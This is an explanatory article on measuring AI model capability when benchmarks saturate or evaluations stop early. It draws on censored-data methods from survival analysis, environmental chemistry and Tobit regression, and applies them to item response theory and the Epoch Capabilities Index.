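# Estimating AI capability beyond the limits of tests: methods for censored and truncated data

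## What does it mean for a model to be more capable than its test can show?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Evaluators report the share of tasks a model gets right, and developers, customers and regulators use that share to compare models and decide what to do with them. This works poorly for the strongest models. When two models both solve nearly every task, the better one has almost no room to score higher, and the result gives only a lower limit on what either can do. Evaluations also stop when money, computing time or staff hours run out, often before anyone knows whether the model would have succeeded.

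Other fields have worked for much longer with quantities they can only partly record, such as the survival times of patients who outlive a study, the concentrations of pollutants too dilute for a laboratory to detect, and the sizes of floods larger than any in the records. Statisticians call such data censored or truncated. Researchers have applied some of the methods for handling these data to AI models, while other uses remain analogies or proposals. Every use requires stating clearly which quantity the test cannot fully measure, and that takes some care for AI capability.

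### From a score to a latent capability

*Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a model that answered 430 of 500 questions. Hardly anyone cares about those 500 questions. People treat the score as evidence of an ability, such as reasoning or coding skill, that it does not show directly. This ability is called latent capability.

Estimating a model's capability from its test score partly means inferring how it would do on similar questions that weren't on the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the share of the fixed set of test questions a model answers correctly, from generalized accuracy, the share it would answer correctly across the wider population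 of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. According to NIST's *New Report*, which announced the publication, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The remaining step is to infer the ability itself from performance on questions of that kind, and more data from the same source doesn't help justify that step. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a hypothetical coding benchmark built from tasks scraped from a popular tutorial site, where the top-scoring models turn out to be those trained on the site. The scores are stable and reproducible, but they measure memory, and adding ten thousand more tasks from the same site would only measure it more precisely.

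Item response theory (IRT), a family of models from educational testing, puts the link between ability and answers into a formula. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the usual choice is the logistic item curve:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

Here θ (theta) is the latent ability of the model, b is the difficulty of the item (a single question or task), a is the item's discrimination, and exp is the exponential function. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance. With a = 1, a model two units above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and a model two units below it 12% of the time; a larger a makes the change from failure to success more abrupt. Analysts estimate abilities and item parameters together from a table of which model got which item right. (METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, bases its time horizons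 on a similar curve, with the time a human needs in place of difficulty.)

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits this curve to language models, treating models as the test-takers, prompts as the items and safe responses as correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether to let the discrimination, a, vary between items. That paper found that a varies roughly tenfold within each of the eight benchmarks it examined, and its statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all of them. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) gives every item the same discrimination (the Rasch model), because item difficulties then stay comparable across suitable groups of models, up to a constant shift. The choice matters a good deal for very strong models. A model that gets 98% of the items at a given difficulty right has an ability about 3.9/a units above that difficulty, which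 is 1.9 units if a is 2 and 7.8 units if a is 0.5.

Using a single θ also assumes that one ability underlies performance on every item. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) describes the hypothesis that one ability governs all planning tasks, but reports evidence for two abilities. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) showed that systems with similar overall performance can have very different levels of the underlying capabilities. The table of answers also covers few models, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a few tens or hundreds of models give much less precise estimates of item parameters than large samples of human test-takers do.

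### The hardest task sets the test ceiling

The item curve shows why a benchmark stops separating models of high ability. Suppose the hardest items have difficulty 2 and discrimination 1. A model with ability 6 gets 98.2% of them right and a model with ability 8 gets 99.8%. On 100 such items the gap is about one and a half answers, roughly the size of the sampling error in either score. The test ceiling is the level of capability above which a benchmark can no longer distinguish models. Benchmarks reach this ceiling gradually, as the gaps between scores shrink. Adding more items of the same difficulty raises the ceiling a little, and adding harder ones raises it more. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* takes the second approach. When its bank of prompts no longer covers a model's ability, a search procedure looks for new prompts that the model passes about half the time.

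A benchmark has saturated when the best models score too close to the top to be told apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this is across 60 text benchmarks, most of which they chose from developers' reports and highly cited papers. They count a benchmark as saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. If a benchmark meets only the first condition, they call it stagnated, and it may start to separate models again when a better method comes along.

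To turn this into a number they compare the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ with the uncertainty in that gap:

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right), \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

where n is the number of test items. An index S near 1 means that the five leaders sit within the noise. By this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high saturation (0.7 or more), and 14 of those 29 showed very high saturation (0.9 or more).

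The count of 29 is less certain than it looks. An ordinary standard error divides the variance by n, the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n instead, so that a few very large benchmarks do not look unsaturated merely because of their size. For a benchmark of 400 questions with a best score of 92% and a fifth-best of 90%, their formula gives an index of 0.95, which is very high saturation. Dividing by n gives 0.38, which falls in their moderate band. When they varied their settings in this way, the ranking of benchmarks held up well (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92), but only 18% to 48% of benchmarks stayed in the same band. The index also uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so it does not test the second condition separately. A benchmark on which the top five models all scored 30% would count as highly saturated. The 29 benchmarks had therefore stopped separating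 the leading models, but those models had not necessarily mastered the tasks.

Age and test-set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in the joint analysis of all factors. The saturated share rose from 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger test sets had lower saturation indices, partly because the formula gives the same gap more weight when n is larger. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

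Several popular safeguards made no visible difference to saturation. Private test sets saturated about as much as public ones, but only eight benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy does not help. Open-ended questions saturated about as much as multiple-choice ones, and generating questions from templates made no significant difference. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Citation counts were no longer associated with saturation once the analysis allowed for age. Akhtar and colleagues had reported the same headline counts in a February 2026 preprint, so the scores predate most of that year's models, and the share of these 60 benchmarks that are saturated is probably higher by now.

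### Budgets, elicitation and the capability ceiling

Even with harder tasks, an evaluation would still be limited by its budget, which is the number of attempts evaluators allow and the number of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) they allow for each attempt. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on any one attempt. Its chance of at least one success is about 8% over eight independent attempts and above 99% over 500, provided someone can recognise the success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) includes the budget in its definition of capability. It distinguishes tasks on which success is effectively impossible for the model as it stands from tasks that the model solves reliably within a small budget, such as eight parallel attempts. Between these are tasks that the model may fail with a small budget but solve with a larger one.

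The remaining limit is elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, agent software, fine-tuning and attempts that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the evaluators failed to elicit it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) listed distinguishing these two cases as an open problem. It also raised the opposite concern, that heavily optimised elicitation may give a model a capability it did not have before.

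Elicitation affects ordinary scores too. Tests of agents, which work through a task in many steps with tools, measure the model together with its scaffold, the software that runs it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, another chapter of the textbook, points out that an IRT ability estimate then partly reflects the scaffold. Even without a scaffold, a model's score on the same items of BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, depends on which of two prompt formats the evaluators use.

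A model's capability ceiling is the most that one fixed model would achieve on a stated kind of task, with the best elicitation and a stated budget. It can be far above or below the test ceiling, which is a property of the benchmark. A model may score 40% on a very hard benchmark, well below the test ceiling, and still be far more capable than its score suggests because the evaluators gave it a poor prompt and only one attempt.

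"True capability" is undefined unless those conditions are stated. Suppose model A always solves the same half of a set of tasks and never the other half, while model B has a 5% chance of solving any task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, A solves 50% and B solves 5%. With a hundred attempts, A still solves 50%, but B solves more than 99%. Which model is more capable therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed. Changing the mix of tasks can also reverse a ranking, as can changing the permitted elicitation, for example from rewording prompts to fine-tuning on worked solutions. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* accordingly uses "ability" only for performance within a specified benchmark domain and evaluation protocol, and warns against reading it as general intelligence.

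### Censoring, truncation and their likelihoods

A censored observation is a case that the observer knows exists, but whose value is known only to lie above, below or between certain limits. If a bathroom scale stops at 140 kg and the needle reaches the end, the person's weight is right-censored at 140 kg. Breheny's *Likelihood construction*, lecture slides from the University of Iowa, gives examples of the other kinds. In a study of when teenagers start smoking that begins following them in high school, the starting age of a pupil who already smokes by then is left-censored. If a patient's cancer screening is clear at 62 and positive at 64, the age at which the tumour appeared is interval-censored.

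A truncated sample contains no cases beyond some limit. Someone who counts stars with the naked eye, for example, misses the faint ones and doesn't know how many there were.

If evaluators stop an AI agent after two million tokens with the task unsolved, the number of tokens it needs is right-censored, provided it would have finished eventually. For a near-perfect benchmark score, censoring is only an analogy. A scale with a 140 kg limit gives a weight for everyone up to that limit and none for anyone heavier, whereas a model's answers involve chance at every level of ability, so the score becomes gradually less informative as ability rises. Tasks that a benchmark's developers discarded before publication are the counterpart of truncated data.

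Statisticians combine complete and partial records through the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under an assumed distribution, viewed as a function of the distribution's unknown parameters. Each independent observation contributes a factor, and the analyst looks for the parameter values that make the product of these factors large. Here f(x) denotes the probability density of the quantity X at x.

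| What the record holds | Contribution to the likelihood |
|---|---|
| The exact value x | f(x) |
| A value right-censored at c | P(X > c) |
| A value left-censored at c | P(X < c) |
| A value interval-censored between l and r | P(l < X < r) |
| The value x, in a sample truncated to values above c | f(x) / P(X > c) |

The division in the last row gives each visible case more weight, because each one implies some number of cases that nobody could see.

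Breheny illustrates the rules with five lifetimes, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 1.6 and 2.7, and an exponential distribution, for which f(x) = λ exp(−λx), P(X > c) = exp(−λc) and the mean lifetime is 1/λ. With all five values, the likelihood peaks at a mean of 1.08. If the study stops at time 1, the two longest lifetimes are right-censored and the peak moves slightly, to 1.03. Dropping those two lifetimes would give 0.37. If the sample instead contains only lifetimes above 1, leaving 1.6 and 2.7, the truncated likelihood peaks at 1.15. Ignoring the truncation would give 2.15.

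The rule for censored values requires noninformative censoring, meaning that the point at which observation stops must carry no information about the unseen value (Guo, 2011, *Censoring and Truncation*). Evaluators break this condition when they cut off runs that look hopeless, a problem called dependent censoring.

### What unlimited data would settle

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the same kind would determine it. If we weighed every adult in a large city on the scale that stops at 140 kg, the share of people above 140 kg would be identified, because we can count the readings at the limit. The average weight would not be, because the heaviest people would get the same reading whether they weighed 141 kg or 200 kg. If we assume that weights follow a bell curve, the average becomes identified, because the part of the curve below 140 kg determines the part above. The figures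 for the heaviest people then come from the assumed shape, which no further weighing on that scale can check above 140 kg.

Having too little data is a different problem, although the two can look alike in practice. If only those of the five lifetimes below 1 enter the sample, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5 remain. The mean lifetime is still identified under the exponential assumption. The likelihood is highest for a mean of about 0.6, but an arbitrarily long mean fits the three values only about 1.4 times worse. Breheny concludes that the adjustment is not meaningful without a lot more data. By contrast, more data would not help with the average weight in the city unless the analyst also had grounds for assuming the bell curve.

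In IRT, adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between them are identified. This is harmless, and analysts set the zero by convention. A more serious identification problem concerns what θ stands for. Suppose four tests fall into two pairs and all the scores rise and fall together across models. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that two related abilities, or one general ability with a narrower one for each pair, can produce exactly the same correlations. The distinction matters for predicting performance on new kinds of tasks, because a general ability would give some reason to expect high scorers to do well on them, while two merely related abilities would give much less.

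## How do other sciences handle values their instruments cannot read?

Environmental chemists encounter censored values mostly at the bottom of the scale. When a laboratory tests river water for a metal, for example, it can report for some samples only that the concentration was below a certain limit. Chemists have argued for decades about how to analyse such results, and most of their methods also work for values too high for an instrument to measure. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Detection Limits Best Practices Guide* (2025), written for organisations that submit water-quality data, covers both cases and uses the term "over-detect" for a reading too high to quantify. Economists and educational researchers have their own model for data with a floor or a ceiling, and it is the closest match to the problem of a saturated benchmark.

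### What a non-detect tells a chemist

The detection limit is the smallest amount of a substance that an instrument can distinguish from zero. *Detection and Quantitation* (2026), a fact sheet from the US Department of Defense's Environmental Data Quality Workgroup, sets the confidence at 99%, so a sample with none of the substance gives a reading above the limit only 1% of the time. But if the true concentration equals the limit, the readings scatter around it and the laboratory misses the substance half the time. A reading below the limit, called a non-detect, therefore doesn't show whether the substance is present.

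For this reason the Department of Defense also has laboratories establish a higher concentration, confusingly called the limit of detection, at which they would fail to detect the substance only 1% of the time. They report non-detects as below that limit. The limit of quantitation is higher still, and is the smallest concentration they can measure with known precision. In the fact sheet's example, the three limits are 2, 4 and 10. Laboratories would record a non-detect as "below 4", treat readings of 3 and 5 as estimates, and treat a reading of 15 as a measurement.

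Each of these limits holds only for a particular combination of substance, material, method and laboratory. Laboratories have to recheck the limits, usually every quarter, by testing samples to which they have added a small known amount of the substance.

### The trouble with filling in a number

Many analysts replace each non-detect with a fixed number and treat it as a measurement. An EU directive on water monitoring (2009/90/EC) set results below the limit of quantification to half that limit when calculating means. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical methods for handling nondetected results in food chemical monitoring data*, describe substitution as still widespread in food safety, partly because international organisations recommend it. Using half the limit has some justification because, as Cameron points out in *Benefits of Monte Carlo Imputation of Non-detects in Environmental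 Data*, it is the expected value of a non-detect if the hidden values are spread evenly between zero and the limit.

Suppose a laboratory with a detection limit of 1 tests ten samples. Six measure 1.2, 1.5, 2.0, 2.6, 3.5 and 6.0, and the other four are below the limit. The mean is 1.68 if the analyst replaces the four values below the limit with 0, 1.88 with half the limit and 2.08 with the limit. If the legal maximum for the mean were 2.0, the site would comply under the first two substitutions but not the third.

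The mean of these ten samples must lie between 1.68 and 2.08 whatever the hidden values are, so substitution does limited damage here, but it can distort comparisons much more. Suppose the laboratory buys an instrument that is ten times as sensitive, and most samples are still non-detects. The filled-in values drop from 0.5 to 0.05, and the record shows a fall in pollution that may never have happened. Helsel (2006), in *Fabricating data*, warned that substitution can create false differences and correlations and hide real ones, and considered it generally unacceptable in research. Substitution also makes results look too certain, because it replaces a range of possible values with a single number. *Administrative Censoring in Ecological Analyses of Autism and a Bayesian Solution* adds that the harm may be negligible when few values are censored and the limit is low compared with most of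 the measurements.

The EPA prefers that laboratories leave a value blank when the instrument cannot read it, and record the limit and its type next to the blank. Analysts can then choose how to handle the value themselves, without mistaking a laboratory's guess for a measurement.

### Two ways to use the limit as a limit

Censored maximum likelihood applies the likelihood rules for censored data directly. The analyst picks a family of distributions, often the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the concentration follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With four samples left-censored at 1, the likelihood is

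$$L(\mu,\sigma) = \left[\Phi\left(\frac{\ln 1-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]^4 \prod_{i=1}^{6} \frac{1}{x_i\sigma}\,\phi\left(\frac{\ln x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here φ is the density of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of the area under it that lies below a given point. For the ten samples, the likelihood peaks at μ = 0.28 and σ = 0.90. The mean of a lognormal distribution is exp(μ + σ²/2), so the estimated mean is 1.98.

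That figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. If the analyst instead assumes that the concentrations themselves follow a bell curve, the same procedure gives a mean of 1.42. This is lower than the mean with every non-detect set to zero, because the fitted curve puts about a quarter of all concentrations below zero, which is impossible.

Regression on order statistics (ROS) assumes a shape only for the hidden values. A common version works like this:

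1. Rank the samples and give each a position between 0 and 1. Since four of the ten are below the limit, they share the range up to 0.4, at 0.08, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.32. The six measured samples share the rest, from 0.49 to 0.91.
2. Convert each position to a z-value, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. A position of 0.08 becomes −1.41 and 0.91 becomes 1.37.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the six measured concentrations against their z-values. In this case the line is ln x = 0.21 + 1.14z.
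4. Read the non-detects off the line, which gives 0.25, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.73, and average them with the six measured values.

The result is 1.87. The four fitted values describe the non-detects as a group, and the data do not show which sample had a concentration of 0.25.

### How the methods perform

Comparing these methods properly requires knowing the hidden values. Antweiler and Taylor (2008), in *Evaluation of Statistical Treatments of Left-Censored Environmental Data*, used about 5,000 samples of water, sediment, plants and animal tissue that their laboratory at the US Geological Survey had analysed with two instruments, one usually far more sensitive than the other. For the non-detects from one instrument, they looked up the other instrument's measurements of the same samples. This gave them 44 data sets in which the hidden values were known.

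In the 32 data sets with less than 70% of values censored, Kaplan–Meier, a survival-analysis method that uses ranks and assumes no particular distribution, performed best overall. Its estimate of the mean was within 5% of the truth in 78% of these data sets, compared with 72% for substituting half the detection limit, 63% for regression on order statistics (ROS) and 44% for lognormal maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood with a normal distribution did even worse. For vanadium in Californian streams, it estimated the 75th percentile at 1.18 micrograms per litre, when the true value was 0.76. In the 12 data sets with more than 70% of values censored, no method gave good estimates of anything except perhaps the standard deviation.

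Antweiler and Taylor tested only summary statistics, such as means and quartiles, while much of Helsel's case concerns comparisons and regressions, so their good results for half the limit do not necessarily contradict him. They also had the laboratory's actual detection limits, whereas many laboratories report non-detects against a higher figure, as the Department of Defense requires. In the fact sheet's example, the reported figure is 4 and the detection limit is 2, so substituting half the reported figure is the same as substituting the detection limit, which was among the worst methods in Antweiler and Taylor's comparison.

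Working rules for heavier censoring differ. *Biomonitoring of Silver in Children and Adolescents from Alcalá de Henares (Spain)* used Kaplan–Meier when less than 50% of values were censored. Between 50% and 80%, it used regression on order statistics (ROS) for fewer than 50 samples and maximum likelihood for more. Above 80%, it reported only high percentiles. Oregon's Department of Environmental Quality generally prefers methods that don't assume a distribution once more than half the values are censored. *Combining statistical methods for detecting potential outliers in groundwater quality time series* cites advice to use ROS only below 50%.

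Sample size made little difference in Antweiler and Taylor's data, but their smallest set had 34 samples. With only ten, there is good reason to distrust lognormal maximum likelihood, because the estimated mean depends on the exponential of σ²/2. If σ in the example were 1.1 instead of 0.90, the mean would rise from 1.98 to 2.4. Methods that agree on the mean can also disagree on the spread. *Attempt of Bayesian Estimation from Left-censored Data* compared four methods on chromium measurements in mineral water, more than half of them censored. The means were all between 0.233 and 0.266 thousandths of a unit, but the standard deviation from maximum likelihood was more than twice that from the other three methods, so conclusions about extreme values would have depended heavily on the method.

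### Tobin's model for a limited outcome

The methods so far describe a single distribution. Often the question is how the hidden quantity depends on something else, such as how pupils' ability grows with time in school. James Tobin, an economist, dealt with this in *Estimation of Relationships for Limited Dependent Variables*, published in Econometrica (1958). Amemiya, in *Tobit Models*, explains that Tobin was studying household spending on durable goods, which cannot be negative. With a ceiling in place of the floor, the model is

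$$y^* = xb + e, \qquad y = \min(y^*, c)$$

where y* is the latent value, y is the recorded value, c is the ceiling, x is a predictor such as time, b is its effect and e is an error that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The likelihood is

$$L(b,\sigma) = \prod_{y_i<c} \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\phi\left(\frac{y_i-x_ib}{\sigma}\right) \prod_{y_i=c} \left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{c-x_ib}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

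Ordinary regression treats a reading at the ceiling as exact, which flattens the slope. If a pupil's ability is 60, 80, 100 and 120 over four years and the test stops at 100, the fitted gain is 14 points a year instead of 20. The Tobit model instead treats the last two scores as meaning 100 or more.

The Tobit model relies on strong assumptions about the errors. The standard version uses a single σ for everyone, and weaker groups, whose scores are all visible, may largely determine it. Suppose the ceiling is 100 and 84% of a strong group are at it. If scores follow a bell curve, the group's mean is one standard deviation above the ceiling. If σ is 15 in this group but 5 in the weaker ones, the model will put the strong group's mean too close to the ceiling, perhaps near 105 when it is really 115. More data of the same kind will not remove this error. Arabmazar and Schmidt (1981) found that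 unequal variance did more damage to Tobit estimates as the censored share grew.

Errors that do not follow a bell curve cause problems mainly far from the visible data. If a case has a predicted value two standard deviations below the ceiling but reaches it anyway, its latent value under a bell curve is on average 0.37 standard deviations above the ceiling. Under a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the average is 0.71 for the same standard deviation. The readings below the ceiling may not be enough to tell the two distributions apart.

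### Pupils who outgrow the test

School tests have produced the most direct evidence on how well the Tobit model recovers gains above a ceiling. Hujar (2022), in *Combatting Ceiling Effects*, used scores from MAP Growth, an adaptive test that gives strong pupils questions from above their grade. Hujar capped the scores artificially at the level of a grade-level test and checked how much of the lost growth a Tobit model could recover. In the whole sample less than 1% of scores hit the cap, and it hardly mattered. Among pupils at or above the 95th percentile it mattered more:

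| Pupils at or above the 95th percentile | Scores at the cap | Monthly growth lost to the cap (points) | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 9.5% | 0.07 | 43% |
| Elementary reading | 7.3% | 0.08 | 62.5% |
| Middle-school mathematics | 14.0% | 0.28 | 21% |
| Middle-school reading | 7.2% | 0.06 | 33% |

At or above the 98th percentile, recovery ranged from 12% to 62.5%. In every group, the Tobit estimate moved in the right direction but not far enough. Part of the shortfall may come from how Hujar set up the model, which used only the highest ceiling even though scores were capped in up to nine rounds of testing. If a pupil hit a lower cap in an earlier round, the model would have treated that score as exact. Choosing pupils for their high scores also truncates the sample from below, which the Tobit model does not account for. The recovery rates are therefore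 a reason for caution about routine use, but they do not show the best the model could do.

Tobit models have performed better in simulations. Koedel and Betts (2009) studied value-added estimates, which measure how much a teacher contributes to pupils' scores beyond what the pupils' earlier results would predict. According to Hujar, they found that a Tobit model improved these estimates substantially, especially when they simulated a minimum-competency test, on which a large share of pupils reach the top score. But simulated data usually satisfy the model's assumptions, and real pupils' scores may not. Even in simulations, several studies that Hujar reviews found that the estimates deteriorated once 40% to 50% of scores were censored.

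A ceiling may even reverse a comparison between groups. High-ability pupils improved faster than their peers on MAP Growth, but pupils identified as gifted improved more slowly than the others on North Carolina's end-of-grade tests, which contain no above-grade material. A ceiling would produce this pattern, although the two data sets also cover different years and define high ability differently.

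Scores at the bottom of a scale can still carry information. Resch and Isenberg (2014), in *How Do Test Scores at the Floor and Ceiling Affect Value-Added Estimates?*, found that pupils in a large urban district who scored at the floor one year scored at or near the bottom in other years too, so the floor scores did not just reflect bad days or random guessing.

### Where AI evaluation fits and where it does not

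These cases have analogies in AI evaluation. A benchmark score at the maximum resembles an over-detect, or a pupil at the ceiling. A model that fails a task in all n attempts resembles a non-detect. With 100 independent attempts, evaluators have a 50% chance of seeing no successes from a model that succeeds 0.7% of the time, and a 1% chance with one that succeeds 4.5% of the time. These rates correspond to the detection limit and the limit of detection, respectively. Like the chemist's limits, they apply only to one method, here one set of tasks, prompts, tools and token budgets. EPA's advice on records also applies to AI evaluation. A record of "no success in 100 attempts" that states those conditions is more useful than "0%" or "cannot do it".

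The Tobit model would be suitable for estimating how fast capability grows with training compute, with the benchmark score as y, compute as x and 100% as c. Without some such correction, a developer whose successive models scored 60%, 80% and then 100% could seem to be making no further progress, just as gifted pupils can seem to learn slowly.

The Tobit model fits benchmark scores only loosely, because a score is a count of right answers, not a continuous reading cut off at 100%. A model that would get 97% of similar questions right has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 100 of them, and a model that would get 99% right has a 37% chance. A perfect score therefore does not place a model above any definite limit. The Tobit model would also treat 99% as an exact reading and 100% as a censored one, although on this test they differ by one right answer, like any other two adjacent scores.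 Its assumption of equal variance fails too. On 400 questions, the standard error of a score is 2.5 percentage points at 50% accuracy but only 0.7 points at 98%.

Censoring describes individual answers better than it describes total scores. The logistic item curve from IRT is equivalent to assuming that a model answers correctly whenever its ability plus a random disturbance exceeds the item's difficulty. Each right answer then puts a lower limit on that sum, and each wrong answer puts an upper limit on it. On this view, all of a benchmark's observations are censored, and if a model gets every item right, we have only lower limits.

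Evaluators also tend to ask a harder question than chemists do. ROS and Kaplan–Meier estimate the mean or percentiles of many samples, and a chemist rarely needs the exact concentration in a single non-detect. Evaluators usually want a figure for the strongest model, which is the one most likely to be at the ceiling. Tobit regression can estimate that figure, but the estimate would depend on the trend among weaker models and the assumed shape of the errors, because the strongest model's own score would show only that it reached the ceiling.

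## Can a benchmark still measure a model that solves nearly all of it?

Suppose an AI model answers all 50 questions on a test correctly. If every question has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, the likelihood of that result in item response theory (IRT) is

$$L(\theta) = \left(\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\theta)}\right)^{50}$$

The likelihood is 0.40 at an ability of 4, 0.88 at 6 and 0.98 at 8. It keeps rising towards 1 without reaching a peak, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the model's ability is infinite.

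The perfect score sets a lower limit on the model's ability. A model with a success rate of p gets all 50 questions right with probability p⁵⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.942. We can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is at least 0.942, which corresponds to an ability of at least about 2.8 on the logistic curve. The score sets no upper limit at any confidence level.

Adding questions of the same difficulty raises the lower limit slowly. A score of 500 out of 500 would put it at 5.1, and each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, all answered correctly, would add about 2.3. Fifty correct answers out of 50 on questions of difficulty 3 would put it higher, at 5.8.

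To get a finite estimate, analysts have to add a prior, a distribution of the abilities they consider plausible before they see the answers. If the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable ability after the perfect score is 2.8. Increasing the standard deviation to 3 raises it to 4.6. With a flat prior from −50 to 50, the average ability is about 27, roughly halfway between the lower limit implied by the perfect score and the upper edge of the prior. The answers are the same in all three cases, so they can't be used to choose between these estimates.

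### Wrong answers in the answer key

Benchmarks can also have a false ceiling below 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that scores level off short of the maximum when some official answers are wrong, because a model that answers those questions correctly loses the marks. Suppose one of the 50 answers in the key is wrong. A model that knows everything then scores 49, and its estimated ability under IRT is 3.9, with a 95% upper limit of 6.9. With a correct key, it would score 50 and both figures would be infinite.

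Analysts can allow for this by giving the item curve a lower maximum:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{d}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

where d is the share of questions with a correct key. The estimate then depends heavily on d. On a benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1, a score of 95% corresponds to an ability of 2.9 if d is 1, 3.9 if d is 0.97 and 4.6 if d is 0.96. If the score equals d, the estimate is infinite again. Evaluators can narrow down d by having experts check the questions that all the strongest models get "wrong".

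### Linking easy benchmarks to hard ones

A harder benchmark helps measure progress over time only if analysts can put its results on the same scale as the old benchmark's. They do this by linking, which uses the results of models tested on both.

Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 88% on A and 12% on B. On the logistic curve, its ability is 2 units above A's difficulty and 2 units below B's, so B is 4 units harder. A second model, which never took A, scores 50% on B. Its ability therefore equals B's difficulty, which is 4 units above A's, so we would expect it to score 98% on A. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so analysts need several models of different abilities that took both benchmarks. A model that scores nearly 100% on A and nearly 0% on B helps very little, because both scores are on flat parts of the curve.

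Ho and colleagues linked 38 benchmarks in this way, using 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They treated each benchmark as a single item on the logistic curve, with its own difficulty and slope, α, in place of the discrimination. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values explained 81% of the variation on average. The estimates were less reliable for the newest benchmarks because few models did well on them, so most scores lay on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks. That error could also inflate the estimated capability of the first model to do well on one, at least until other strong models take the same test.

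The research organisation Epoch AI, where several of the paper's authors work, publishes a continuously updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the index. The scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By November 2026, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index.

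### What a saturated score adds to the index

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* called the index "saturation-proof" when it launched. This is true only while the index includes benchmarks that the best models have not saturated. If a model scored 100% on all 41 benchmarks, linking would give only a lower limit on its capability.

Under the current rules in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjustments to put the benchmarks on a common range. Epoch then uses all of the model's scores, including those near the limits. The rule stops the prior from determining a published ECI, but it also means that a model that scores above 90% on all but three of its benchmarks gets no ECI.

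The treatment of individual perfect scores is more questionable. In 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian version of the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the change as giving better-justified uncertainty estimates. The new version assumes that scores follow a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch changes a score of 100% to 99.9% and treats it as an exact reading. Chemists make a similar substitution for non-detects. With the noise parameter at 0.1, the middle of Epoch's prior, the likelihood of a perfect score is highest for a model with an expected score of about 99%, and about 45 times lower for a model with an expected score of 99.99%. A perfect score therefore counts slightly against very high capability. Treating it as right-censored, by using the probability of a score of 99.9% or more, would remove this effect.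 The difference is probably small for models with many scores in the middle range.

Scores just below the maximum are informative, but they give less precise estimates of capability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post that uses Epoch's public code, estimates that on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a score of 50% corresponds to an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% to 176, give or take 4. The calculation divides the noise in the score by the steepness of the curve relating ECI to expected score, αp(1 − p), where p is the expected score. The curve is about five times flatter at 95% than at 50%, so the same noise produces about five times as much uncertainty in the ECI.

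That calculation assumes equal noise at every level, although the post acknowledges that scores tend to vary less near the limits. In Epoch's current formula, the noise is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so it shrinks near the limits. With that change, the uncertainty at a score of 95% would be about 1.7 points instead of 4. Benchmarks with shallower slopes remain informative over a wider range, but they measure less precisely. A model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, but only about 13 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, even though Epoch estimates the same difficulty for both.

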